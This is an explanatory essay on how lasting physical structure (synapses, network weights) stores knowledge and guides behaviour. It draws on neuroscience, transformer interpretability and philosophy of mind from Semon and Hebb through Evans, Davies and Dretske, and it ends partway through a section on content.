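# How stored knowledge in physical structure guides action in brains and neural networks

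## Background: how a physical system holds what it has learned

When a rat learns a maze, or an artificial neural network learns to name the capital of France, it undergoes a lasting change. In the rat, the change is mainly in the nervous system, which consists of cells called neurons and connections between them called synapses. An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple units, and learning changes the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Those numbers are stored in memory chips, so this change is physical too. *Stored structure* is any lasting physical arrangement, in a brain or a machine, that learning has changed and that affects later behaviour.

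Whether knowledge consists in such structure depends on three questions. The first is whether learning leaves a lasting structure. The second is whether that structure, rather than something else that changed during learning, causes the later behaviour. The third is whether the structure counts as knowledge *of* something, such as the maze or France. The answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others. Months of guitar practice leave calluses on a player's fingertips as well as changes in her brain. The calluses last and affect how she plays, but nobody calls them knowledge of a song. A trained rat may carry a lasting change that came from the stress of training and has nothing to do with how it runs the maze.

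### Semon's engram and Hebb's synapse

The usual word for the physical trace of a memory, *engram*, comes from the German zoologist Richard Semon. In *The Mneme*, first published in German in 1904, Semon (1921) defined it as "the enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance produced by a stimulus". By irritable substance he meant any living tissue that responds to stimulation. Neuroscientists now use the word more narrowly, for the lasting physical change in a brain that holds a particular memory.

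Semon distinguished two effects of a stimulus. The first is a state of excitation in the tissue, which lasts while a light shines or a stone strikes and fades within seconds or minutes after the stimulus stops. The organism then appears to be just as it was, but its capacity to react has changed. The second effect, the engram, is whatever accounts for this change.

Semon's example is a young dog that some boys pelt with stones. The dog sees the boys bend down and throw, and it feels the pain of the stones. Before that day, the sight of a boy stooping produced no particular reaction in it. Afterwards, that sight alone makes the dog run off with its tail between its legs, generally for the rest of its life. As evidence that the dog had learned, Semon required a stimulus that could not produce the reaction before the experience and can produce it now, so the animal's behaviour has to be compared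 before and after. Pain from a second stone would not be evidence, since stones also hurt dogs with no such history.

This argument gives good reason to think that something lasting changed in the dog, but it doesn't show what changed. Semon declined to speculate on the neural mechanism, according to *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*. The same article quotes a modern definition by the psychologist Morris Moscovitch, who describes an engram as a physical condition that is necessary for a memory but is not yet a memory. The dog's engram fits that definition because it stays inactive until a boy bends down. Semon also used the word more broadly than anyone does today. *The Emergent Engram* points out that he counted heredity as a kind of memory and believed that offspring could inherit engrams from their parents' experience.

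In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed what the change might be. He postulated that when neuron A repeatedly helps to make neuron B fire, that is, send out an electrical pulse, some growth or chemical change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. Groups of neurons that are often active together would grow into what he called a cell assembly, in which activity in one part sets off the rest. Hebb himself called the general idea an old one, and Brown, Bligh and Garden (2021), in *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, show how much of this had already been proposed. Nineteenth-century writers had disagreed over whether memory was a persisting movement in the brain, a persisting trace or a persisting disposition. Hebb included both movement and trace, with ongoing activity holding a memory for a short while and changed connections holding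 it permanently. His book cites neither Semon nor the engram, but in a 1945 summary, quoted in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, he wrote of a "dynamic" trace alongside a "structural engram".

Hebb offered the postulate as an assumption, and researchers still dispute whether synapses hold memories. Karl Lashley, the American psychologist who popularized the word "engram", was an early opponent of the synaptic theory. He removed parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from rats that had learned mazes. Brown and colleagues recount that the rats lost more of their memory the more tissue he removed, and that he concluded no single cortical area held the memory. His conclusion doesn't settle whether synapses hold memories, because connections can hold memories without keeping each one in a particular place, even in a network with only two connections.

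### Weights, activations and the transformer

A unit in an artificial network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, usually passes the sum through a simple function, and sends on the result, called its *activation*. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

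After training, the weights stay fixed during use unless someone trains the network further. The activations last only while the network processes an input. This is nearly Semon's distinction between the engram and the passing excitation, except that researchers can inspect both directly in an artificial network.

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A separate procedure picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "moon". The weights fix those probabilities. A model can also use information from its prompt without any change to its weights. If a user writes that her cat is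 called Miso and then asks for the cat's name, the model can answer correctly, but the name exists inside the network only as activations. It is gone in a new conversation unless some program has saved the text outside the network and puts it back into the prompt.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text: for each token it computes how much to draw from the tokens before it. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, writes the MLP layer as

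FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the list of numbers at one position. Each row of K is a pattern, or "key", and the product x · Kᵀ measures how well x matches every key. The function f turns these match scores into activations. Each row of V is a "value", a list of numbers that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the activation for the matching key. *TIDE* (2026) describes the two halves in the same way, the first as a detector of patterns and the second as the source of specific information. K and V consist of weights, so they last. The match scores are activations.

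One view, which goes back to work by Geva and colleagues in 2021, is that a transformer stores facts in its MLP layers and uses attention to handle relations within the text at hand. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports further training of language models on mathematical theorems, adjusting either all layers or only the MLP layers, and the MLP-only versions did about as well on most tests. So the MLP layers have room for such knowledge, but this comparison cannot rule out that the attention layers would have served equally well. The survey *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also lists a rival hypothesis in which attention matters more for storage. It seems right to treat the division of labour as something still to be tested.

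*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests more directly what causes the answers. It uses a very small, one-layer transformer that receives a string of junk tokens containing one meaningful key and has to produce the value for that key. When the researchers replaced the MLP with one that held a different set of facts, the transformer's answers followed the new MLP more than 99% of the time, which shows that the stored facts determined the answers. But the researchers had to change the standard design to get this result, for instance by removing the connections that let information bypass the layers, so it does not show that an ordinary language model keeps its facts this separate from the rest of the network.

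### Two facts in two weights

How can connections hold a fact without any one of them holding it? Take a network with two inputs, one output and the weights W = (3, 1). It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products:

- for the input (1, 1), the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4;
- for the input (1, −1), the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2.

The network thus holds two "facts": 4 goes with (1, 1), and 2 goes with (1, −1). The weights follow from these two pairs by a simple rule. Multiply each input by its answer, add the results and take half:

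W = ½ [4(1, 1) + 2(1, −1)] = ½ [(4, 4) + (2, −2)] = ½ (6, 2) = (3, 1)

The rule works because the two inputs do not overlap. Multiplying (1, 1) by itself, place by place, and adding the results gives 2, while doing this with (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives 1 − 1 = 0. So when (1, 1) comes in, the output is ½ (4 × 2 + 2 × 0) = 4, and the other fact contributes nothing. When (1, −1) comes in, the output is ½ (4 × 0 + 2 × 2) = 2. The ½ cancels the 2 that each input gives when multiplied by itself.

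Step-by-step training reaches the same weights. They start at (0, 0), and each step adds half the error times the input. For the input (1, 1), the network returns 0, which is 4 too low, so the step adds (2, 2). For (1, −1), it again returns 0, which is 2 too low, so the step adds (1, −1). The weights are now (3, 1).

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the rule, in which the table of weights is the sum, over all facts, of each value multiplied by its key. They call such a store a Hebbian memory. The name fits because each fact changes a weight by the product of the activity at its two ends, much as in Hebb's postulate. Unlike Hebb's postulate, the rule can also weaken a connection, as when the second fact lowered the second weight from 2 to 1.

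Where, then, is the fact that 4 goes with (1, 1)? The first weight is half the sum of the two answers. Someone who knew only that it is 3 would know that the answers add up to 6, which allows 4 and 2 but also 5 and 1. The second weight is half their difference. Someone who knew only that it is 1 could not tell 4 and 2 from 10 and 8. Neither weight holds either fact, and the two together hold both. Change the first weight from 3 to 5 and the answers become 6 and 4. Both rise by 2, because both inputs have a 1 in the first place. (To change one answer and spare the other, one has to adjust both weights together, which is the difficulty behind attempts to edit single facts in language models.)

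In this arrangement, called *distributed storage*, each item is spread over many connections, and each connection serves many items. Damage anywhere would therefore do some harm to everything, and more damage would do more harm, which is similar to what Lashley saw. His results with rats are weaker evidence for distributed storage than they may seem, because rats can use sights, smells and textures to find their way through a maze, and a larger wound may have deprived them of more of these cues.

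Facts stored in the same connections can interfere with one another. Suppose the same network should also return 7 for the input (1, 0). It now returns 3, an answer it was never taught. The squared length of (1, 0) is 1, so the rule adds 7(1, 0) without halving, and the weights become (10, 1). The three answers are then 11, 9 and 10, all of them wrong. The new input overlaps with both old ones, so the new fact changes the old answers and the old facts change the new one. Garcia and colleagues call this interference cross-talk. Two weights cannot store all three facts, because the first two already determine both weights.

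Larger networks can store much more. A great many lists of a thousand numbers can have almost no overlap with one another, and a network that only has to choose among possible answers can tolerate some leakage. Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the network scores the right answer higher than every other answer. They prove that, under a technical condition, an MLP layer gives exactly the same outputs as a Hebbian memory that works on transformed inputs. They also construct MLPs that store a number of facts proportional to N / log N, where N is the number of weights, and no design can exceed that rate.

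The result is evidence against each fact having its own unit, though *TIDE* cites reports of such "knowledge neurons". Picking one answer out of 65,536 takes only 16 bits of information, while a single MLP unit that reads and writes lists of a thousand numbers has about two thousand weights. Storing one fact per unit would waste nearly all of them, yet language models appear to store facts at close to the best possible rate. Garcia and colleagues therefore have a fair case that facts share units, but their argument is about capacity and does not show how a trained model stores any particular fact.

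The small network also shows that answering two of the three questions can leave the third open. We can read its structure, and changing a weight changes its outputs, but the pair (3, 1) doesn't determine whether the 4 is a price, a temperature or just a number.

### What can be done with a network and not with a brain

Anyone with the file of weights can make an exact copy of an artificial network. Lemley and Cooper give the everyday example of a company that downloads an openly released model to its own server. Nobody can copy a brain this way. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of artificial networks, writes that laboratories around the world can examine the same network and build on one another's findings about a single unit in it. He adds that neuroscientists soon lose access to an interesting neuron they have reported, because probes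 cannot stay in place indefinitely, animals die and neurons change.

A researcher can also read every weight in a network and record every activation for millions of inputs. Olah noted in 2021 that even a full map of which neurons in a brain connect to which would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. An experimenter cannot return an animal to the state it was in before a test, but can routinely reload a network's weights, give it the same input, change one thing and see what differs. In Semon's terms, one can compare before and after without the effects of any other history.

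Many systems choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts even though the weights never change. If the system always takes the most probable token, the same prompt should produce the same text. Lemley and Cooper report that with this method, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B produced an effectively verbatim copy of the first Harry Potter book, and did so again on the different hardware they tried. They add that numerical precision and other details of how the program runs can sometimes change which token is most probable.

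Having complete access to a model's weights is also far from understanding them. In an ordinary text file, one can point to the ones and zeros that encode a sentence. Llama's weights evidently encode the Harry Potter book in some form, but nobody can point to its location in the same way. Lemley and Cooper say that even the people who build such models typically do not know what the models retain or where.

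## Philosophical arguments on whether behaviour alone shows stored knowledge

The evidence that Llama has stored the first Harry Potter book is the text it produces. We mostly judge what other people know the same way, from what they say and do. Philosophers disagree about what such behaviour shows. Some hold that knowing something just is being ready to behave in certain ways, so there is no further inner fact to look for. Others hold that knowledge is the inner state that produces this readiness, so two systems could behave alike even if only one has the knowledge.

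### Knowledge as a disposition

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. A glass is fragile, for example, if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that many words for states of mind work like "fragile". In his example, to believe that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin is to be ready to skate warily, warn other people, agree when someone calls the ice thin and shudder at the thought of falling through. Ryle thought it a mistake to treat the belief as a hidden inner event behind this readiness. Skills fit his account especially well. As *What a Theory of Knowledge-How Should Explain* notes, philosophers who follow him say that intelligent action embodies practical knowledge, which shows itself in abilities or dispositions. Their opponents say that all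 knowledge has content that one could state in a sentence.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that reliable prediction is the test of whether a system really has beliefs. An observer who takes what he called the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and wants. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Opponents can use this description to predict the program's moves even if no line of its code corresponds to it. The early queen moves may result from many instructions that each concern something else.

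In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel defends a more recent version of dispositionalism, in which a person believes something when she has the relevant pattern of dispositions to behave, feel and think. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject the view but illustrate it well. Someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will go there if she wants to make a Manhattan, and will be disappointed if she finds only rye.

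The main rival to dispositionalism is *representationalism*, the view that to believe something is to stand in the right relation to an inner representation with that content, for instance by having it stored and ready for use in reasoning. Schwitzgebel objects that this view commits its defenders to too much about how the mind is built. Some everyday cases support him. Suppose a woman reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, but drives towards it anyway and remembers the email only when she gets near. A dispositionalist can say that, as she drove, she had some of the dispositions involved in believing the bridge was closed and lacked others, and that this fully answers the question of whether she believed it. Similarly, someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127, but it would be odd if her brain held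 a separate entry for every number.

Representationalists have an answer to both cases. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish storing a belief from getting access to it, so the driver may have stored the news about the bridge and failed to retrieve it in time. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that it was parallel to a certain railway and that the railway ran east–west. On their account, he could hold these inconsistent beliefs because he stored them separately and seldom retrieved them at the same moment. As for the planets, a person may store only that there are eight and infer that there are fewer than 127 when someone asks. Other things being equal, she should then take longer to agree to the inferred claim than to the stored one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that other things are often not equal, since recalling an old password can take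 longer than working out something new. But their claim about storage leads to a testable prediction about behaviour, which a bare list of dispositions does not.

### The state behind the disposition

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong argued that if an unstruck glass would break when struck, something about the glass as it is now must make this true, such as the way its molecules hold together. Philosophers call this the *categorical basis* of the glass's disposition to break. Armstrong took the disposition and its basis to be the same state, which people first identify by its effects and scientists later describe directly. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he similarly described mental states as inner states apt to cause certain behaviour, and he identified them with states of the brain. Semon's argument about the dog has the same form, and neither argument specifies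 what the inner state is like.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition alone does not cause action. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they say a disposition to act likewise produces no action until some mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist may reply that the disposition's categorical basis causes the action. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask whether this basis is neural or psychological. If it is neural, they say, the belief that Paris is in France will correspond to an enormous list of unrelated brain states, because nobody has found one kind of brain state that goes with it in everyone. If it is psychological, it will consist of representations, and the dispositionalist will have conceded the main point.

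The argument for the neural half of this dilemma seems hasty. Glass, ice and dry biscuits all break easily, but for different physical reasons. Likewise, a particular physical state could cause the behaviour in each believer without being the same kind of state in all of them. Learning could explain why such different states produce such similar behaviour, since training corrects a system until it behaves correctly, whatever structure it started with.

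Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have better evidence from card sorting. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer errors than people told to make a pile of the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the inner representation. Someone following the negative instruction sees a spade, recognises it as a spade and then has to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can count speed and errors among the dispositions, but must then explain why they differ between the two instructions, and that explanation will probably involve what goes on inside the person.

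They also appeal to a 1959 study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Subjects spent a long time on a deliberately boring task, turning knobs, and then agreed to tell the next subjects that it had been fun. Those who received $1 for lying later rated the task higher than those who received $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept the usual explanation that the $1 group believed they were decent people but had lied for no good reason, and resolved this conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Such a conflict seems to require inner states whose contents can contradict one another. However, the psychologist Daryl Bem explained such results without inner conflict. On his account, the subjects notice that they praised the task for almost nothing and conclude that they must have liked it. The study therefore supports stored representations less strongly than the card sorting does.

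A dispositionalist can accept all these internal mechanisms and still say that the word "belief" refers to the dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should take beliefs to be whatever successful explanations rely on. This part of the dispute is largely about what "belief" means, and settling it would not settle whether a lasting structure causes the behaviour.

### Block's machine

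In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every typed conversation that could fit into an hour and store those in which one party's contributions all make sense. When a human judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the line that follows. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person for the whole hour. Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they chose the conversations.

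Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, and an hour allowed thirty turns, the machine would have to be prepared for 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ different series of questions, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew it couldn't be built, but he needed only a conceivable machine, because he was arguing against the claim that the right behaviour guarantees intelligence.

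A dispositionalist can argue that if no real system could hold such a table, then any real system that talks sensibly for an hour must work in some other way, and its conversation is good evidence that it does. She can also point out that an hour of typing covers a small part of what a person is disposed to do. The machine's table has no replies for a second hour, and the machine does not feel disappointed when the bourbon is gone, so on Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism it fails to match the pattern for belief. Block could enlarge the table to cover a lifetime of bodily movements, but no table entry would give the machine feelings. A dispositionalist who leaves feelings out of her account may have to grant that the enlarged machine has beliefs. The case therefore shows that behaviour cannot guarantee the right kind of internal workings, though it can still be evidence of them.

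Block's machine has a lasting structure, its table, that causes its answers. The table's organisation seems to be the problem, because each answer depends only on its own entry, which no other answer uses.

### Evans's hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans worked out how to detect such a difference in organisation. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) sets out Evans's example, a simple language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

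One speaker, the list speaker, has a separate inner state for each of the 100 sentences. Another, the word speaker, has one state for each of the 20 words and combines them by the rule that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named is as the predicate describes. Both speakers understand every sentence identically, so no test of their current understanding can tell them apart. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, in which crediting someone with a disposition means saying that an underlying state causes the relevant pattern of behaviour. In the word speaker, two such states together explain her response to any one sentence, and each state helps explain her responses to the ten sentences that contain its word.

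The two speakers learn differently from the same ten sentences, chosen so that each of the 20 words appears once. If the word speaker learns what these ten mean, and already knows the rule of combination, she can work out the other 90. For example, after learning "Fa" (John is bald) and "Gb" (Harry is happy), she understands "Fb" and "Ga" the first time she hears them. The list speaker understands only the ten sentences she has learned.

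The two speakers also forget differently. If injury or disease destroys the word speaker's state for "F", she loses exactly the ten sentences with "F" in them. If she loses "a" as well, she loses 19 sentences, since "Fa" belongs to both groups. If the list speaker loses ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten share a word is about one in 866 billion, because there are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences out of a hundred and only 20 of them, one for each word, have this property. Even one such loss would therefore be very strong evidence against a list whose entries fail independently.

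The last condition matters, as Martin Davies showed in 1987 with a case that *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts. A speaker stores a list of 100 sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the grid alive, and when the supply of one fails, a whole row or column loses its contents. This speaker will lose sentences in groups that share a word, just as the word speaker does, although she stores nothing about individual words. Davies therefore added a test based on revision. Suppose both speakers learn that "Fa" now means that John is bearded. The word speaker will revise all ten sentences with "F", whereas the grid speaker will revise only the cell for "Fa".

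Davies also used revision to settle whether the rule for combining names and predicates is stored once or separately with each predicate. Wright points out that Evans speaks of 20 states, though the theory he describes has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for the rule of combination. Building the rule into each predicate would reduce the number of axioms to 20. A change to a single shared rule should affect all 100 sentences, while a change to one predicate's copy should affect only ten.

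*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the worry that someone could invent a new nutrient story that copies the pattern of revision as well. Someone probably could, but the mechanism would have to become more contrived with each test it passed. One could also examine the speaker's brain. Evans thought that a good account of the brain would decide between the two descriptions. Wright objected that we would first need evidence about learning and loss to determine which account of the brain to accept. This was largely true of human speakers in 1986. With an artificial network, a researcher can start with the mechanism instead, by changing a weight directly and seeing which answers change.

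Evans called the word speaker's states *tacit knowledge*, meaning that an internal causal structure matches the rule and produces the behaviour, though the rule isn't written out inside her. He did not think these states were beliefs. A rat that has been sick from a food will avoid it, but does little else with what it has learned. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it, warn her family, take tiny doses to build up resistance or feed it to an enemy, depending on what she wants. The state for "F" is more like the rat's, because its only use is in understanding sentences with "F". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state isn't knowledge at all, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts.

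Wright also objects that we could describe the word speaker with the plain list of 100 sentence meanings and add that some single physical state is involved in all her responses to sentences with "a". This description would fit the evidence from learning and loss equally well, without mentioning that the state concerns John. The objection is sound, but Evans's tests can still show that one state is causally involved in all ten responses. A separate argument has to establish what the state is about.

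### Davies's conditions and the transformer

In 1990, Davies stated three conditions for tacit knowledge in an artificial network. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they do, in the ordinary sense that "Paris" stands for Paris. *Causal systematicity* requires that the processing follow the pattern of meaning. Many different prompts about the Eiffel Tower should all get the answer "Paris" through one shared mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor". A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers and fail this condition, as the list speaker does. *Syntactic structure* requires that all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower have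 some physical property in common, such as one pattern of activation, which brings the shared mechanism into play. (Davies's "syntax" has nothing to do with grammar.)

Davies denied that complex networks could meet the condition of syntactic structure. A network with distributed representations may have one pattern of activation for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". He argued that if the inputs about coffee have no pattern in common, nothing guarantees that they all engage the same mechanism. His argument implies that a distributed network has no more tacit knowledge than a lookup table. This is odd, because nearly all the answers in a distributed network share nearly all the weights, whereas each answer in a table has its own entry.

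Budding replies that the pattern need not be identical. A transformer starts with lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for words with similar meanings. She proposes that similarity is enough if it leads the network to process similar inputs in similar ways. For causal systematicity, she relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed weights in one MLP layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to other wordings of the same fact and mostly did not affect unrelated facts, as one would expect if the edit had altered a common factor.

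Similarity may not be enough. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate probably have similar embeddings, since both are famous European landmarks, yet the network has to give different answers about them. Budding would need to say how similar two inputs must be to count as sharing a property. Her evidence that similar inputs get similar processing is again that edits carry over to other wordings. The same results therefore support both causal systematicity and syntactic structure, although Davies meant the shared property of the inputs to explain why the processing is systematic. Budding may also concede too much to Davies in one respect. A transformer's first layer gives the word "coffee" the same embedding in every phrase, apart from any information about position, and later layers add the context. Prompts that contain the words "Eiffel Tower" therefore do share something identical at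 the start. Weaker similarity is needed only for prompts that describe the tower without naming it.

Meng and colleagues made the model give a new answer across many wordings. This is good evidence because it is closer to Davies's test by revision than to the test by loss, where a failing nutrient can produce the same result. But an edit shows only that a change in one place can alter all these answers, not that the original fact was stored there. Budding mentions a later finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that edits in other places work about as well, which is hard to reconcile with a single common factor in a known location. She also notes that edits sometimes fail to carry over or disturb unrelated answers, that a fact may be spread over several layers, and that the model, GPT-J, is an early one. She calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right for the claim that GPT-J has some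 causal common factors. The evidence is weaker still for the claim that it has one for each fact.

### Can one belief cause an act if all beliefs share the weights?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion from distributed storage. They argued that we ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states that we can gain, lose and act on one at a time. Suppose Alice believes that she can send her email from the office and that she can talk to her research assistant there, and she wants to do both. Either belief would be reason enough to go, but we assume there could be a fact about which one made her go this morning.

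They then trained a small network, with 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, to judge 16 statements such as "dogs have fur" true or false. They trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, and its weights differed throughout. Neither network had a weight or unit that stored only "dogs have fur". Every judgment used weights that were also used for the other statements. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored statement caused a given output. They also concluded that if human memory works like this, nobody has beliefs in the everyday sense, but they did not claim to have shown that it does. Philosophers call the view that there are no beliefs *eliminativism*.

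The two-weight network from the previous section is a good test of this argument. Both weights serve both facts, but the weights (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2), which came from learning that 4 goes with (1, 1), and (1, −1), which came from learning that 2 goes with (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the whole answer comes from (2, 2), so in a good sense the first stored fact produced the answer and the second did not. The first fact can even be removed alone. Subtracting (2, 2) leaves the weights (1, −1), and the network then returns 0 for (1, 1) but still returns 2 for (1, −1). Shared weights therefore do not by themselves prevent a single stored item from causing a single output.

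The facts separate less cleanly when their inputs overlap. After the network also learned that 7 goes with (1, 0), its answer to (1, 1) was 11, with 4 coming from the original fact about (1, 1) and 7 from the new one. Both stored facts contributed to this wrong answer, much as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would expect. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much stored items interfere with one another, and they would have to measure that interference in a brain before applying the argument to people.

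Andy Clark, in *Connectionist Minds* (1990), replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for beliefs at the wrong level of description. NETtalk, a 1980s neural network, learned to turn written English into speech sounds. When researchers grouped its patterns of activation by similarity, the patterns for vowels separated from those for consonants, and versions of the network with quite different weights showed much the same grouping. These groups could therefore help explain what the network does, although no single weight corresponds to any of them. In Alice's case, the belief that made her go would be the one whose pattern of activation occurred that morning. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected to identifying beliefs with activations, because Alice keeps her beliefs while she is asleep. That is a fair objection to treating activations as the beliefs themselves, but it has less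 force if the weights hold the belief and the activation is the event through which it acts.

Paul Smolensky (1995) looked for beliefs in the weights instead. He argued that holding a particular belief can be an exactly defined property of all the weights together, even if no part of the network holds that belief alone. The small network shows how this could work. If its two weights are u and v, it returns 4 for (1, 1) whenever u + v = 4, and 2 for (1, −1) whenever u − v = 2. Each equation is a line on the graph of all possible weight pairs, and the network stores both facts because its weights, (3, 1), are the point where the lines cross.

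A property of the whole can also matter to what happens. A brick is heavy and red all the way through, but only its heaviness matters when it breaks a window. Similarly, u + v = 4 explains the answer to (1, 1), while u − v = 2 has no bearing on it. Such properties aren't the separate inner parts that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought beliefs had to be, but everyday talk of beliefs probably never required separate parts. Livet (1995), in *Connexionnisme et fonctionnalisme*, likewise argues that the networks eliminativists value also fit a functionalist reading, in which a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays. He adds that such networks combine what they have learned systematically, but only within the context of their training. This limit also applies to Evans's tests.

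## Philosophical arguments on what a stored structure is about and whether that matters to behaviour

The weights of the two-weight network don't determine what its answers are about. The same seems to be true of a synapse. It affects the next neuron through its chemistry and strength, and one with the same chemistry and strength would have the same effect in an animal that had never seen a maze. This raises the question of what we explain when we say that a synapse or a weight carries knowledge *of* something. Philosophers call what a state is about its *content*, and many have worried that content makes no difference to behaviour.

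The American philosopher Fred Dretske compared the problem to a brick that breaks a window. The brick breaks the glass because of its weight and speed, and it doesn't matter that it comes from Hoboken. In a passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes, he raised the worry that our beliefs cause our actions in the same way, so that their being beliefs is as irrelevant to what we do as the brick's origin is to the window breaking.

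### Dretske's two kinds of cause

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that content explains why a system is wired the way it is. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the idea with a thermostat that opens a garage door on a warm day. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is the reason the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The owner may have wired it that way to let the dog out in warm weather, which we couldn't learn from studying the strip and the motor. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the program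 are the structuring causes.

Dretske's account of content starts with what he calls *indication*. One state of affairs indicates another if the two reliably go together. An unusually wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth, and in a dry region it also indicates a year of heavy rain. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the strict version, in which a sign indicates a fact only if, under fixed background conditions, the fact is certain given the sign. Indication in this sense can never be mistaken. Beliefs can be mistaken, so Dretske adds the idea of *function*. The engineer who built the thermostat put the strip there because its bend indicates the temperature, so the strip's function is to indicate the temperature. If the strip jams, it fails to perform this function and represents the room as warmer or colder than it is.

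Learning can do what the engineer did. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on, but not if it presses in the dark. Some state in the rat's brain, C, occurs whenever the light is on. At first C has no effect on the rat's paw. After enough rewards, C causes the pressing movement, M. If C had not occurred with the light, the rewards would not have linked it to M. So C now causes M partly because C indicates the light. On Dretske's account, this gives C the function of indicating the light and makes it a simple belief that the light is on. Electrical pulses still trigger each press, but what C indicates helps explain why those pulses now reach the paw.

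Lockery and Stich checked this scheme against the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which biologists had traced a simple kind of learning to particular synapses. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. When experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron later produced a stronger withdrawal, but an unpaired sensory neuron did not. The change was at the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

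The slug's case differs from the rat's in that the shock came whatever the slug did, and the synapse existed before training and only grew stronger. Lockery and Stich argue that neither difference undermines Dretske's account, since this synapse, rather than its neighbour, still grew stronger because its neuron indicated the touch that went with the shock. That seems right, so his account can apply to a stored structure that biologists have actually found.

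### Which content, and does it come too late?

Monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a poison from the milkweed they feed on, and birds that eat monarchs soon learn to avoid them. The birds also avoid viceroys, a harmless species that looks like the monarch. Lockery and Stich ask what the bird's learned state represents. Both species trigger this state, but only poisonous monarchs gave the bird the foul taste that taught it to avoid them. Dretske's account implies that the state represents only poisonous monarchs.

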